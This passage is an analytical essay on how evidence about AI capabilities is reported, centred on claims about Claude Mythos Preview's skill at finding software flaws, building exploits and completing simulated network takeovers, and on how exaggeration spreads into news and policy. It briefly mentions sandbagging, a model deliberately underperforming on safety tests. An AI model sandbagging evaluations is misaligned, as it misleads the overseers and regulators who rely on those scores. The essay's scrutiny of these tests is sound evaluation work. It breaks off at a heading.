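Mythos Preview also found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. This is an existence claim, and it holds because OpenBSD's developers have patched the flaw. The search took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues pointed out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the fair figure is the cost of the whole search. If "several dozen" means about 40, the average cost per finding was around $500.

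Anthropic also claimed to have found "thousands" of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, but it couldn't describe most of them because over 99% had no patch yet. It published cryptographic hashes for some, so that outsiders could later check that it had the files on them in April. Anthropic based its estimate of how many were serious on 198 reports that hired security experts had reviewed. The experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

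Sampling error on 198 reports is modest, with a Wilson interval of 84% to 93%. Selection matters more, because Anthropic sent its most severe findings to the reviewers first, so the 198 were not a random sample of the thousands of reports. Carlini and colleagues made their estimate conditional on the same rate holding for the rest, which could be checked by May.

### Three security companies reply

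Within two days, the start-up AISLE published a reply, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. AISLE runs its own AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, so it competes with Anthropic's offering. Fort took a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the one function that contained it, and added some background about where the function's data came from. He then asked eight small or cheap models to assess the function. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. On a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, one model gave the full explanation and another gave part of it.

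Fort concluded that the advantage in AI security lies in the system around a model, which is what AISLE builds. He also wrote that his tests did not show that small models could find and exploit the flaw on their own.

Then a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the small models the repaired version of the function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the check with six models, running each one three times on each version of the code, and added the results to his article on 9 April. The models flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs but labelled the repaired code safe in only 6 of 18. Three of the models never labelled it safe.

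A program that answered "vulnerable" every time would also have scored 18 out of 18 on the flawed code. If a model raised false alarms at the rate Fort measured, 12 in 18, the maintainers of a project with 1,000 sound functions would have to read about 667 false reports. The rate on ordinary code would probably be lower, because Fort tested repaired functions, which closely resemble the flawed ones, and the prompt asked about vulnerabilities. But the original eight out of eight result did not measure false alarms, which a useful detector must also limit.

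Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, instead gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the complete files containing the same two flaws (*Needles and haystacks*, 2026). It ran each model eight times on each file. None of the 80 runs fully matched either flaw, and only three named the right function as their main finding. When Semgrep supplied just the function, the models came much closer.

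Vidoc Security also sells a product that finds and fixes vulnerabilities. For *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, its staff used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with an open-source coding agent. The model first divided a file into pieces, then a separate agent examined each piece. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, but GPT-5.4 never found it. Both models produced only partial results on two more showcased flaws.

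| | What the model saw | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE | One function, with background | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| Semgrep | A whole file | 0 of 40 runs in full | 0 of 40 runs in full |
| Vidoc | A file in pieces, one agent per piece | 6 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs |

Most of the disagreement comes from how much searching the tester had already done. Fort pointed the models at the right few lines. Semgrep's and Vidoc's staff both chose the file, but Semgrep's left the model to search it, while Vidoc's made the model go through it piece by piece. Opus 4.6 failed all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs on OpenBSD and passed all three of Vidoc's. If the setup made no difference, a split that extreme would occur by chance once in 165 tries.

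Comparing results by "run" can also obscure how many attempts each run allows. In Vidoc's FreeBSD test, one run involved 42 pieces of code, so up to 42 agents had a chance to report something. Vidoc didn't say how many false reports they produced, so readers can't tell whether the search was good or just flagged everything.

Semgrep and Fort also used different pass rules. In Semgrep's tests on the isolated FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro named the right function as the main finding in all 24 runs. Semgrep still recorded no full matches because its rule also required a specific detail about the flaw. Under a looser rule, Semgrep's result on this function would look much like Fort's.

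Semgrep's zeros are also weaker evidence than they look. A model that finds a flaw in 5% of its runs will miss it eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time, and Anthropic had used a thousand runs on OpenBSD. None of the three companies tested Mythos Preview itself, and Anthropic hasn't reported how often Mythos Preview finds the OpenBSD flaw when it starts from the right file. The companies' tests are evidence that older models could do more of the work of finding flaws than Anthropic's announcement implied, but they have almost no bearing on the Firefox exploits, because none of them asked a model to build a working exploit.

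Each company also concluded that customers need the kind of product it sells. Semgrep joked about this, calling one finding that favoured its own approach "not unwelcome".

### Tests of Mythos itself

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body with no product to sell, tested Mythos Preview in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested whether the model could take over a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

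The difference between three complete attacks out of ten and none out of ten has a p-value of 0.21, so the complete attacks alone don't show that one model is better than the other. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no consequences for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI said it couldn't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

A month later, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version had completed the same attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second network, which no model had managed before, in three of ten. AISI's first test had used an early version, and the stronger one was what Anthropic's partners had received on 7 April, although Shah wrote that Mythos appeared to have gained new capabilities. Six completions in ten attempts, against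 none for Opus 4.6, gives a p-value of 0.01, so the model that Anthropic made available was clearly better than Opus 4.6 on this network.

#### ExploitBench

Two larger tests of exploit building appeared in May. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) used 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, with all its normal defences switched on. Each model received a description of the flaw and the code that repaired it. An automatic checker then tested the model's work for up to 16 abilities, from reaching the flawed code to taking complete control. Lee and Brumley are both at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley also works for the security company Bugcrowd.

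In the standard setup, Mythos Preview took complete control with 18 of the 41 flaws, and none of the eight publicly available models did so with any. If Mythos Preview were no better than the next-best model, all 18 differences would favor the same model about once in 130,000 tests. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's strongest public model at the time, took complete control with one flaw when it ran in OpenAI's own software.

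Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, give a higher figure for Mythos Preview, 21 of 41, in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. They reached 21 by adding results from a second setup, in which the software sometimes prompted the model to keep going or to finish. Each setup had three trials, so a flaw counts toward the 21 if any of six attempts succeeded. The other models still scored zero with the setups combined. Anthropic ran the Claude trials itself, but Lee and Brumley checked the transcripts.

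Taking complete control of a hardened browser engine is another long task in which every step has to work, and the public models regularly completed the early steps. The difference between 0 and 18 matters to anyone defending a browser, but it probably exaggerates how much the underlying skill improved.

#### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. In the main test, the standard defences were off and each model had two hours per flaw. Academics designed the benchmark, but the paper also has authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including two who had worked on Anthropic's April assessment.

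| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux (193) | All (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 |
| Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 |

These counts include only successes that used the intended flaw, as judged by another model. If other routes also count, Mythos Preview broke in 226 times and Opus 4.6 broke in 36 times. The stricter rule is right for testing whether a model can exploit a given flaw, though a real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked.

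### Ahead of which models?

Mythos Preview had 157 successes, about ten times as many as Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's announcement used this kind of comparison. The increase is nearly threefold when measured against GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model that had 54. GPT-5.5 had 120, or 13% of the flaws, only 4 percentage points behind Mythos Preview. The 95% interval for that gap is about 1 to 7 points if the two results are treated as separate samples. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the Linux flaws.

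Part of the apparent break came from Anthropic's weak starting point. Its earlier models had been far behind OpenAI's at building exploits, so any model that caught up would have looked like a leap. Cheng and colleagues made a similar comparison with 12 flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. In a simulation with eight tries per contract, Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. Every model they compared came from Anthropic, and a dollar total depends heavily on whether a model cracks one or two valuable contracts.

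Some sceptics went further and said that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests they may have thought so because some of the results they relied on came from the early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, and because several of the tests were nearly saturated.

The size of the jump depends heavily on the test. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were 72 points apart in the Firefox test, but 16 points apart on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can trigger known flaws. Anthropic's system card reports CyberGym scores of 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI uses a later figure of 74% for Opus 4.6, which cuts the gap to 9 points.

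Epoch AI, which is not a security company, combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building, into a cyber version of its Capabilities Index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

This is the best single estimate of the jump, because it compares the model with a forecast and includes other companies' models in the trend. However, Epoch AI says that much of the lead comes from big gains on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and a smart-contract test. Anthropic built the smart-contract test and supported the development of ExploitGym and ExploitBench, which weakens the estimate. Only AISI's tests were independent of Anthropic, and they also show a big gain.

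AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat even the faster trend by a wide margin. Since models from two companies broke from the trend, the break can't be only an effect of comparing Mythos Preview with its weaker predecessors.

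It was unclear in May whether the two models marked a faster trend or a single jump. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 36.7% on one set of simulated attacks, up from 29.2% for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI calls the improvement modest. That would fit a single jump followed by ordinary progress, but two months is too short to tell.

### Better at finding flaws, or more searching?

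The claim about finding vulnerabilities is harder to judge, because organisations began searching much more when they got the new model. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Nobody knows how many flaws organisations would have found by spending the same amount on Opus 4.6.

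The most detailed case is Firefox, whose maker, Mozilla, had early access to the model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports 271 flaws found with the model and fixed in a single release. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month through 2025.

Mozilla attributes the rise to better models and much better software for directing them. Its staff had built that software with Opus 4.6 and had already found an impressive number of flaws before they switched models. About 37 of April's fixes came from the same software running other models. That number can't be fairly compared with 271 either, because Mozilla doesn't say how much it ran each model. Mozilla is well placed to answer the question by running both models through the finished software with the same budget.

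The result for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, is evidence against a step change. Several AI scanners had already checked its code. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Any remaining flaws were ones those tools had missed, so testing on curl favoured Mythos Preview. But if few flaws were left, even a much better scanner couldn't have found many. One project isn't enough to tell whether Mythos Preview was no better than the earlier tools or curl had little left to find. Epoch AI concluded that it was unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget.

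#### What the reviewers confirmed

By 22 May, outside reviewers had tested Anthropic's April estimate on a much larger sample. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 findings in open-source projects as high or critical, and that reviewers had checked 1,752 of them. Six independent security firms engaged by Anthropic did nearly all of the checking. The reviewers found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real vulnerabilities but rated only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. The Hacker News (2026) reported 1,726 real findings, probably including some that the model had rated as less serious.

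The 90.6% is close to April's 89%, but the two figures measure different things, so one does not confirm the other. The April figure was the share of reports on which the experts and the model agreed about severity. The nearest equivalent in May comes from the real vulnerabilities that the model rated high or critical. Reviewers also rated 69% of them high or critical, which is well outside the April interval. The model overrated the severity of the other 31%, so April's agreement rate did not hold.

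"Thousands" would still be accurate if reviewers confirm 62.4% of the 6,202 findings as high or critical, which would make nearly 3,900. That assumes the unreviewed findings will be confirmed at the same rate as the reviewed ones, which isn't certain because Anthropic prioritizes the most severe.

In the latest count, from a disclosure dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November, 6,009 of the 6,376 findings that the firms had reviewed were real vulnerabilities (94.2%). The count covers findings by other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview. It also includes flaws that someone had already reported or that the maintainers don't plan to fix. Maintainers had patched 629.

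A high share of real findings isn't evidence of a jump by itself. In April, Carlini and colleagues said that Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by Opus 4.6, all of them genuine. Most were flaws that a standard tool can verify automatically. Epoch AI thinks that Mythos Preview's real advantage in this work may be fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws matter. Some partners' reports support the claim about false alarms, but judging by the 69%, a person probably still needs to check which flaws matter.

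### Which parts of the claim held

The claimed step change in building exploits was real. Mythos Preview beat every other model on tests with different items and different checkers, and it was well ahead of a trend that included other companies' models. A reasonable estimate of its lead is seven months, though it could have been as short as three. The announcement reported much larger ratios because it compared the model with weak predecessors on a test where almost all the successes came from two flaws.

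Anthropic was also right that the model had found thousands of real vulnerabilities, although it overstated how reliably the model rated them. Nobody has shown that earlier models, with the same budget and equally good software around them, would have found far fewer. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc couldn't settle the question without access to Mythos Preview, and the organisations that had access were busy fixing their code.

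## How do these results reach public opinion and policy?

Few people will read the dental developer's own account of her test. Most will get a version that others have shortened, perhaps several times. Her result might travel like this:

| Stage | Wording | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Her notes | The new model solved 9 of my 12 maintenance jobs in one attempt each, judged by my own tests. The old one solved 1. | |
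| Her post | The new model solves 75% of my jobs, up from 8%. | The number of jobs, the attempts and the checker |
| A news story | New AI model can do 75% of a developer's work. | Whose jobs they were and how she chose them |
| An investor's note | AI can now replace most developers. | Any sign that the claim began as a test |

A result on twelve jobs has become a prediction about a profession, even though nobody lied and each version is a plausible summary of the one before.

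A result can become misleading when a retelling leaves out a single detail. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking puzzles that no model could solve before April 2025. The trade newsletter Resilient Cyber left out the date and described them as challenges "that no prior model had solved", which makes a year of progress look like a sudden jump by one model.

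A retelling can also omit the source of a claim. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, states as fact that Mythos found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, without attributing the claim to Anthropic, the model's developer. The passage also omits how many attempts the model needed and which defences were switched off.

### Exaggeration in health news

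*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) measured how exaggeration passes from one stage to the next in health news. It compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011, with the journal articles behind them and with 668 related news stories. If a study found that stressed people drank more wine, for instance, a story claiming that wine causes stress counted as an exaggeration.

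| Claim that went beyond the journal article | Press releases that made it | News stories that made it, if the press release did | News stories that made it, if the press release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to change behaviour | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect, from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans, from research on animals or cells | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration, but most of it was already in the press release. For claims about cause and effect, the odds that a news story exaggerated were about 20 times as high when the press release also exaggerated (95% interval 7.6 to 51).

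The study can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggerated stories, because an enthusiastic scientist might have oversold a finding to both the press office and a reporter. The study also used the journal articles as its baseline, so it missed any exaggeration in the articles themselves.

Press releases that exaggerated didn't clearly get more coverage. Of those with exaggerated advice, 59% got at least one news story, compared with 52% of those without, a difference that chance could explain. Caveats didn't seem to reduce coverage. Of the press releases with a caveat about cause and effect, 69% got coverage, compared with 51% of those without, although few had one.

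Press offices may be able to overstate findings less often. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found fewer causal overstatements in press releases issued after the earlier research, though the timing alone doesn't show that the research caused the drop.

All these figures are about health research, and AI news could be better or worse. Many AI claims first appear in a company's launch post or a developer's thread, with no journal article that a reporter could check them against, which probably makes AI news worse. Anthropic did publish a system card with Mythos Preview, though, and a reporter who read it could have learned that almost all of the 181 Firefox exploits used the same two flaws.

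### The bank meeting of 7 April 2026

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of five major banks at the Treasury to warn them about it. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Its unnamed sources said the officials wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to take precautions. Canadian officials and bankers held their own meeting that Friday.

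Anthropic had briefed senior officials and industry figures before the model's release, according to a source quoted in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), a Reuters report. Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* adds that the company had been consulting CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

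None of these three accounts mentions any test of the model other than Anthropic's own. ExploitBench and ExploitGym didn't appear until May. US officials may have seen early results from AISI, which tested the model in April, or run tests themselves, but the published evidence suggests they were relying on what Anthropic told them.

The meeting was also a little less dramatic than the word "summons" suggests, because its date reflected convenience as well as alarm. Most of the bank chiefs were already in Washington for other meetings, and White House adviser Kevin Hassett said that Bessent "brought them over to the Treasury". Hassett also spoke of "a sense of urgency", and Bloomberg reported that officials arranged the session at short notice.

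Anthropic claimed publicly that the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. One success against each would be enough to make that claim true. A bank deciding how much to spend on defence needs a rate, such as how often the model could break into a well-defended network, and at what cost, which AISI's test did not establish. Bloomberg noted that none of Anthropic's examples was specifically about financial institutions, although one browser attack would have let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

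Bloomberg's sources link Mythos directly to the meeting, so the model almost certainly prompted it. It is unknown which of Anthropic's results persuaded the officials, and the Firefox figure may have played a large part or none.

In the Yale article, Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, criticises the procedure, pointing out that the meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. If one of the banks later suffers a break-in, shareholders could argue that its directors ignored a warning, and investors could complain that its public filings left out a known risk. A regulator could call the bank's security unreasonable given what its chief executive had heard. No court has decided whether a private warning of this kind creates legal duties, and without a record neither side could establish what Bessent and Powell said.

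Shah contrasts this with the US pipeline rules that followed the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline. Anyone could examine the facts of that attack, whereas the banks can't verify the basis of the April warning. He wants agencies to define in advance what justifies such a meeting, and to give everyone who attends a confidential written summary. One of his conditions is a credible technical assessment that a model's abilities go well beyond the earlier baseline, which amounts to evidence of a step change. He doesn't require that anyone other than the developer make it, so under his procedure agencies would have recorded Anthropic's claims without testing them.

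### How AISLE's test grew as people cited it

People who doubted Anthropic's claims also left out caveats. Fort, AISLE's founder, had given small models only the function that contained each flaw. For the OpenBSD flaw, he also told them what kind of arithmetic problem to consider. The models had no tools and ran no code. He called their results an upper bound on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous search, and wrote that Mythos was almost certainly capable "to an outstanding degree".

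The user dominicq posted Fort's article on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, under a new headline, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*. The post had 345 points within about two hours. Commenters quickly objected, but anyone who saw only the headline missed their objections. One commenter compared Mythos to a dog that finds a tennis ball in the Amazon jungle, and the small models to dogs released in the square kilometre where the ball was known to be. Another pasted in Fort's own caveat.

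Tunguz, a venture investor, passed the result on to technology investors in *The jagged frontier of AI security*. He wrote that every model had found the FreeBSD flaw ("Eight for eight") and that "The models are ready." He reported that most of the models raised false alarms on repaired code, but he left out the isolated function and the hints. He also cited "a false-positive test spanning 25 models" in which small models did better than most of the leading ones. That test had only one item, a short piece of Java code, so the number of models makes it sound like a larger study than it was.

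Some press coverage was more careful than its headlines. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* explained that Fort had used code snippets, reported the false alarms, and said that Mythos might still be better at building working attacks. Most of this appeared well into the article.

Security experts repeated the short version too. Schneier (2026) wrote in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* on 13 April that AISLE had replicated the vulnerabilities Anthropic found, though he added that finding a flaw is different from using it in an attack. About six hours later, a reader commented under the post that AISLE had told the models exactly where to look. The following month, Schneier wrote in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that AISLE had "reproduced Anthropic's published results". This was a bigger claim than April's, because Anthropic's published results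 included working exploits and Fort had not asked any model to build one.

Readers could also easily mistake one test for three independent confirmations. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport repeats a claim from an essay by Gary Marcus that the head of the AI company Hugging Face had reported a test of small models, but the quoted words are from Fort's article. Newport then lists "several more similar findings", starting with Fort's experiment and followed by Schneier, who had cited AISLE.

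Fort himself has since made a larger claim. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he says that AISLE's full system matches Mythos at discovering new flaws. He supports this with different evidence, flaws that software maintainers have confirmed, which suits the claim better but doesn't strengthen the April test.

Fort had added the false-alarm results to his article by 9 April, four days before Schneier's first post. The Decoder and Tunguz passed them on, but people who had already shared the headline had little reason to return to the article. A correction is also less interesting to share than a headline like "Small models matched Mythos", and it takes a paragraph to explain why the test was easier. The MIT curriculum paper also spread widely before three students rechecked any of its answers. These cases are too few to show how much less corrections spread in general.

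### "Something Big Is Happening"

Matt Shumer's claim was not based on a test, so there were no test caveats to lose as it spread. In February 2026, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) compared the moment to February 2020, just before Covid changed everyone's lives. Shumer, who runs the AI start-up OthersideAI and invests in the field, wrote that the newest models "aren't incremental improvements" and that most people who work at a screen should prepare for AI to take over much of their job. The post had nearly 50 million views on X when Marcus replied in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*. A view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, so many fewer people will have read it.

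Shumer's main evidence is his own work. He tells the model what app he wants, leaves for four hours, and returns to find that it has written tens of thousands of lines of code, clicked through the app and revised it. He says the result is "usually perfect", but doesn't say how many apps he has tried this with, how many failed, or whether anyone else checked them. He also mentions an unnamed partner at a law firm who finds AI significantly better every couple of months.

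The claim is believable if it means only that this can happen. Marcus concedes that something had changed and that people could leave the newest systems to work alone more than before. A friend of his who is a skilled programmer reported the same experience, except that the right answer came out only "sometimes". "Sometimes" and "usually" differ in how often the answer is right, which neither of them measured.

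The original essay cited one measurement, METR's time horizon. Marcus objects that Shumer didn't say the horizon is based on a 50% success rate, so readers would assume that a model with a five-hour horizon can reliably do five-hour tasks. He also objects that the measure covers only coding. The shortened version in Fortune omits METR and cites no other measurement.

Marcus adds that Shumer's earlier claims about a model of his own didn't replicate. That history matters more here than it would for a published test, because readers had only Shumer's word to go on, but it doesn't refute the essay. Some of Marcus's evidence is also anecdotal, such as a writer's complaint that Claude Code had replaced her sound files with subtly wrong ones.

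Other replies accepted the progress but disputed the conclusions. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing…*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed that AI could do complex tasks at record speed but called the rest of the essay irresponsible. Techdirt's *If You’re Going To Defend AI And Whine About Its Critics* recommended the essay and quoted the story about the four hours, bringing it to another audience.

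Better evidence, from an Epoch AI analysis, has since supported part of what Shumer wrote. It found a real acceleration, mainly in programming and mathematics. But Shumer also made the much broader claim that no computer work was "safe in the medium term". METR found much shorter time horizons on tasks that involve looking at a screen than on coding tasks, which suggests that success at coding was a poor guide to office work in general.

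The essay's effects are hard to determine. Shumer mentions that software companies had lost $1 trillion in market value in one week that month. The essay can't have caused the fall, which came first, although someone who read about both together might assume it did.

### A forecast that leans on one laboratory

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, used much stronger evidence than Shumer. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

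Three months later, the group moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they mean AI researchers that a company would choose on their own over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. The group called METR's assessment of Anthropic "the single biggest source" of the change.

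METR's estimate passed through several steps to become a date. Scores on Anthropic's internal index had been rising by about 15 points a year and then rose by about 29, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which agrees with a simple calculation:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

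They then ran their forecasting model and kept only the simulations in which the speed-up had reached 1.7 by November 2026. In the median simulation, the superhuman researcher arrives in February 2027.

Both the overall acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall acceleration from 1.3-fold to threefold. If AI's share is still 80%, the same formula gives an AI speed-up of 1.24-fold to 2.6-fold. If AI accounted for only half of a 1.9-fold acceleration, the speed-up would be 1.45-fold.

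The group's August models had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. A result that surprising is a reason to doubt the model, but also some reason to doubt the measurement. Filtering the simulations at 1.7 assumes that only the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues also tried other methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They warned that they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors, but thought these were unlikely to change the overall conclusion.

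Their methods overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The filtered model uses METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, and another method extends Anthropic's published graph of how far it had automated its own research. If Anthropic's experience is unusual, both methods will err in the same direction.

The kind of claim also changed. METR had measured progress on well-specified tasks, but a superhuman researcher would also have to decide which questions are worth asking. The forecasters model this "research taste" separately, but they have to infer how quickly it is improving.

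Press coverage of the forecast kept many of the caveats. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on a large Chinese news site, gave METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and the wider range from other methods. It stressed that the 80% was a guess and noted that METR's public report omitted the evidence for ruling out computing power as the cause. Mowshowitz also put the range beside the headline figure. METR had stated these limits prominently, which made them easier to repeat.

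Lifland and colleagues say that if their forecast is right, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow frontier AI development, ideally through an international agreement.

### Company thresholds and EU law

A result has the most direct effect when a rule already specifies what should follow from it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments, includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI rather than, say, more computing power.

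METR's estimate of 1.9 is just below two, and its interval extends well to either side. The baselines may also differ, because AI may already have been helping during METR's baseline period, which ran to October 2025. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Someone else could conclude from the same interval that the matter was undecided.

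The words "or expects" make the exact estimate less important. Anthropic first told investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Acting on expectations lets a company prepare before a danger arrives, but leaves the company to judge when the rule applies.

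The EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models have "high-impact capabilities" and so pose systemic risk (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*). Developers of those models have extra duties, including assessing and reducing the risks. The Act as passed in 2024 also presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, so a model can qualify without a benchmark score. Drafts of the accompanying code of practice mentioned benchmarks as one way for developers to assess risk.

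Eriksson and colleagues work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, though they wrote in a personal capacity. They reviewed about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks, and grouped the problems under nine headings. The problems include poor documentation, leaked test data, tests that don't measure what their names suggest, and developers who game the results. They recommend examining benchmarks as closely as the models they test.

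The review deliberately focused on critical papers, so a regulator can't use it to estimate what share of benchmarks is faulty. It does show that researchers in many fields have found serious problems, including in some of the best-known tests. A company's private safety test may have the same faults and get less outside scrutiny.

A small test is especially unreliable when its score is compared with a fixed threshold. Suppose a rule applies to any model that solves at least half of 20 dangerous tasks. A model with a true success rate of 40% would reach the threshold by luck about 24% of the time, while one with a true rate of 60% would fall below it about 13% of the time. If the developer could run three such tests with fresh tasks and report only the lowest score, the 60% model would fall below the threshold about a third of the time.

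A high score helps a company in a launch announcement, but a low one may spare it a costly safety requirement. A poor test setup is enough to produce a low score without cheating. Meta, for instance, had used tests to rule out dangerous cyber abilities in its model, but the model did far better on those tests once other researchers improved the setup. Eriksson and colleagues also discuss "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

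### False alarms and missed warnings

Officials can't always wait for a good test. If they ignore a real jump in hacking ability, criminals may get a similar model before banks have fixed their software. If they act on a false report of one, they waste money and people take the next warning less seriously.

How much evidence policymakers need depends on what they plan to do. Suppose a real jump in AI ability would cause $100 billion of damage. A private briefing costs $1 billion in extra security work and prevents a quarter of the damage, so it is worth holding if the chance of a real jump is above 4%. A year-long ban on such models costs $40 billion and prevents three-quarters of the damage, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 53%. These numbers are invented, but with any similar numbers, the same uncertain claim could justify the briefing and not the ban.

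Shumer's advice to try AI for an hour a day and save some money passes this test better than his predictions do, because following it does little harm if he is wrong. His comparison with Covid is less helpful. People remember the warnings of February 2020 because they came true, and forget false alarms much more easily, so we can't tell from one famous success how often such warnings are right.

The sceptics' version of Mythos was also risky. A bank's security team that read only that the myth had "crumbled" might have put off urgent repairs, and Anthropic's claim about building exploits turned out to be right. The warning of 7 April was therefore reasonable, even though the public evidence for it came from one company's account of its own tests.

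Officials who act early can recheck the evidence soon afterwards. AISI and several research groups published much better evidence on Mythos within two months of the meeting. But because Bessent and Powell left no written record, the banks can't easily compare what they heard in April with what later tests confirmed.

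## What should a report of a small evaluation state?

If the dental developer had posted the number of jobs, the attempts and the checker along with her scores, a journalist could have repeated those details and a sceptic could have checked them. There is no official guidance on how to report small, self-built tests. The eight-line form below is based on the errors described so far and is not an established standard.

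### Eight lines

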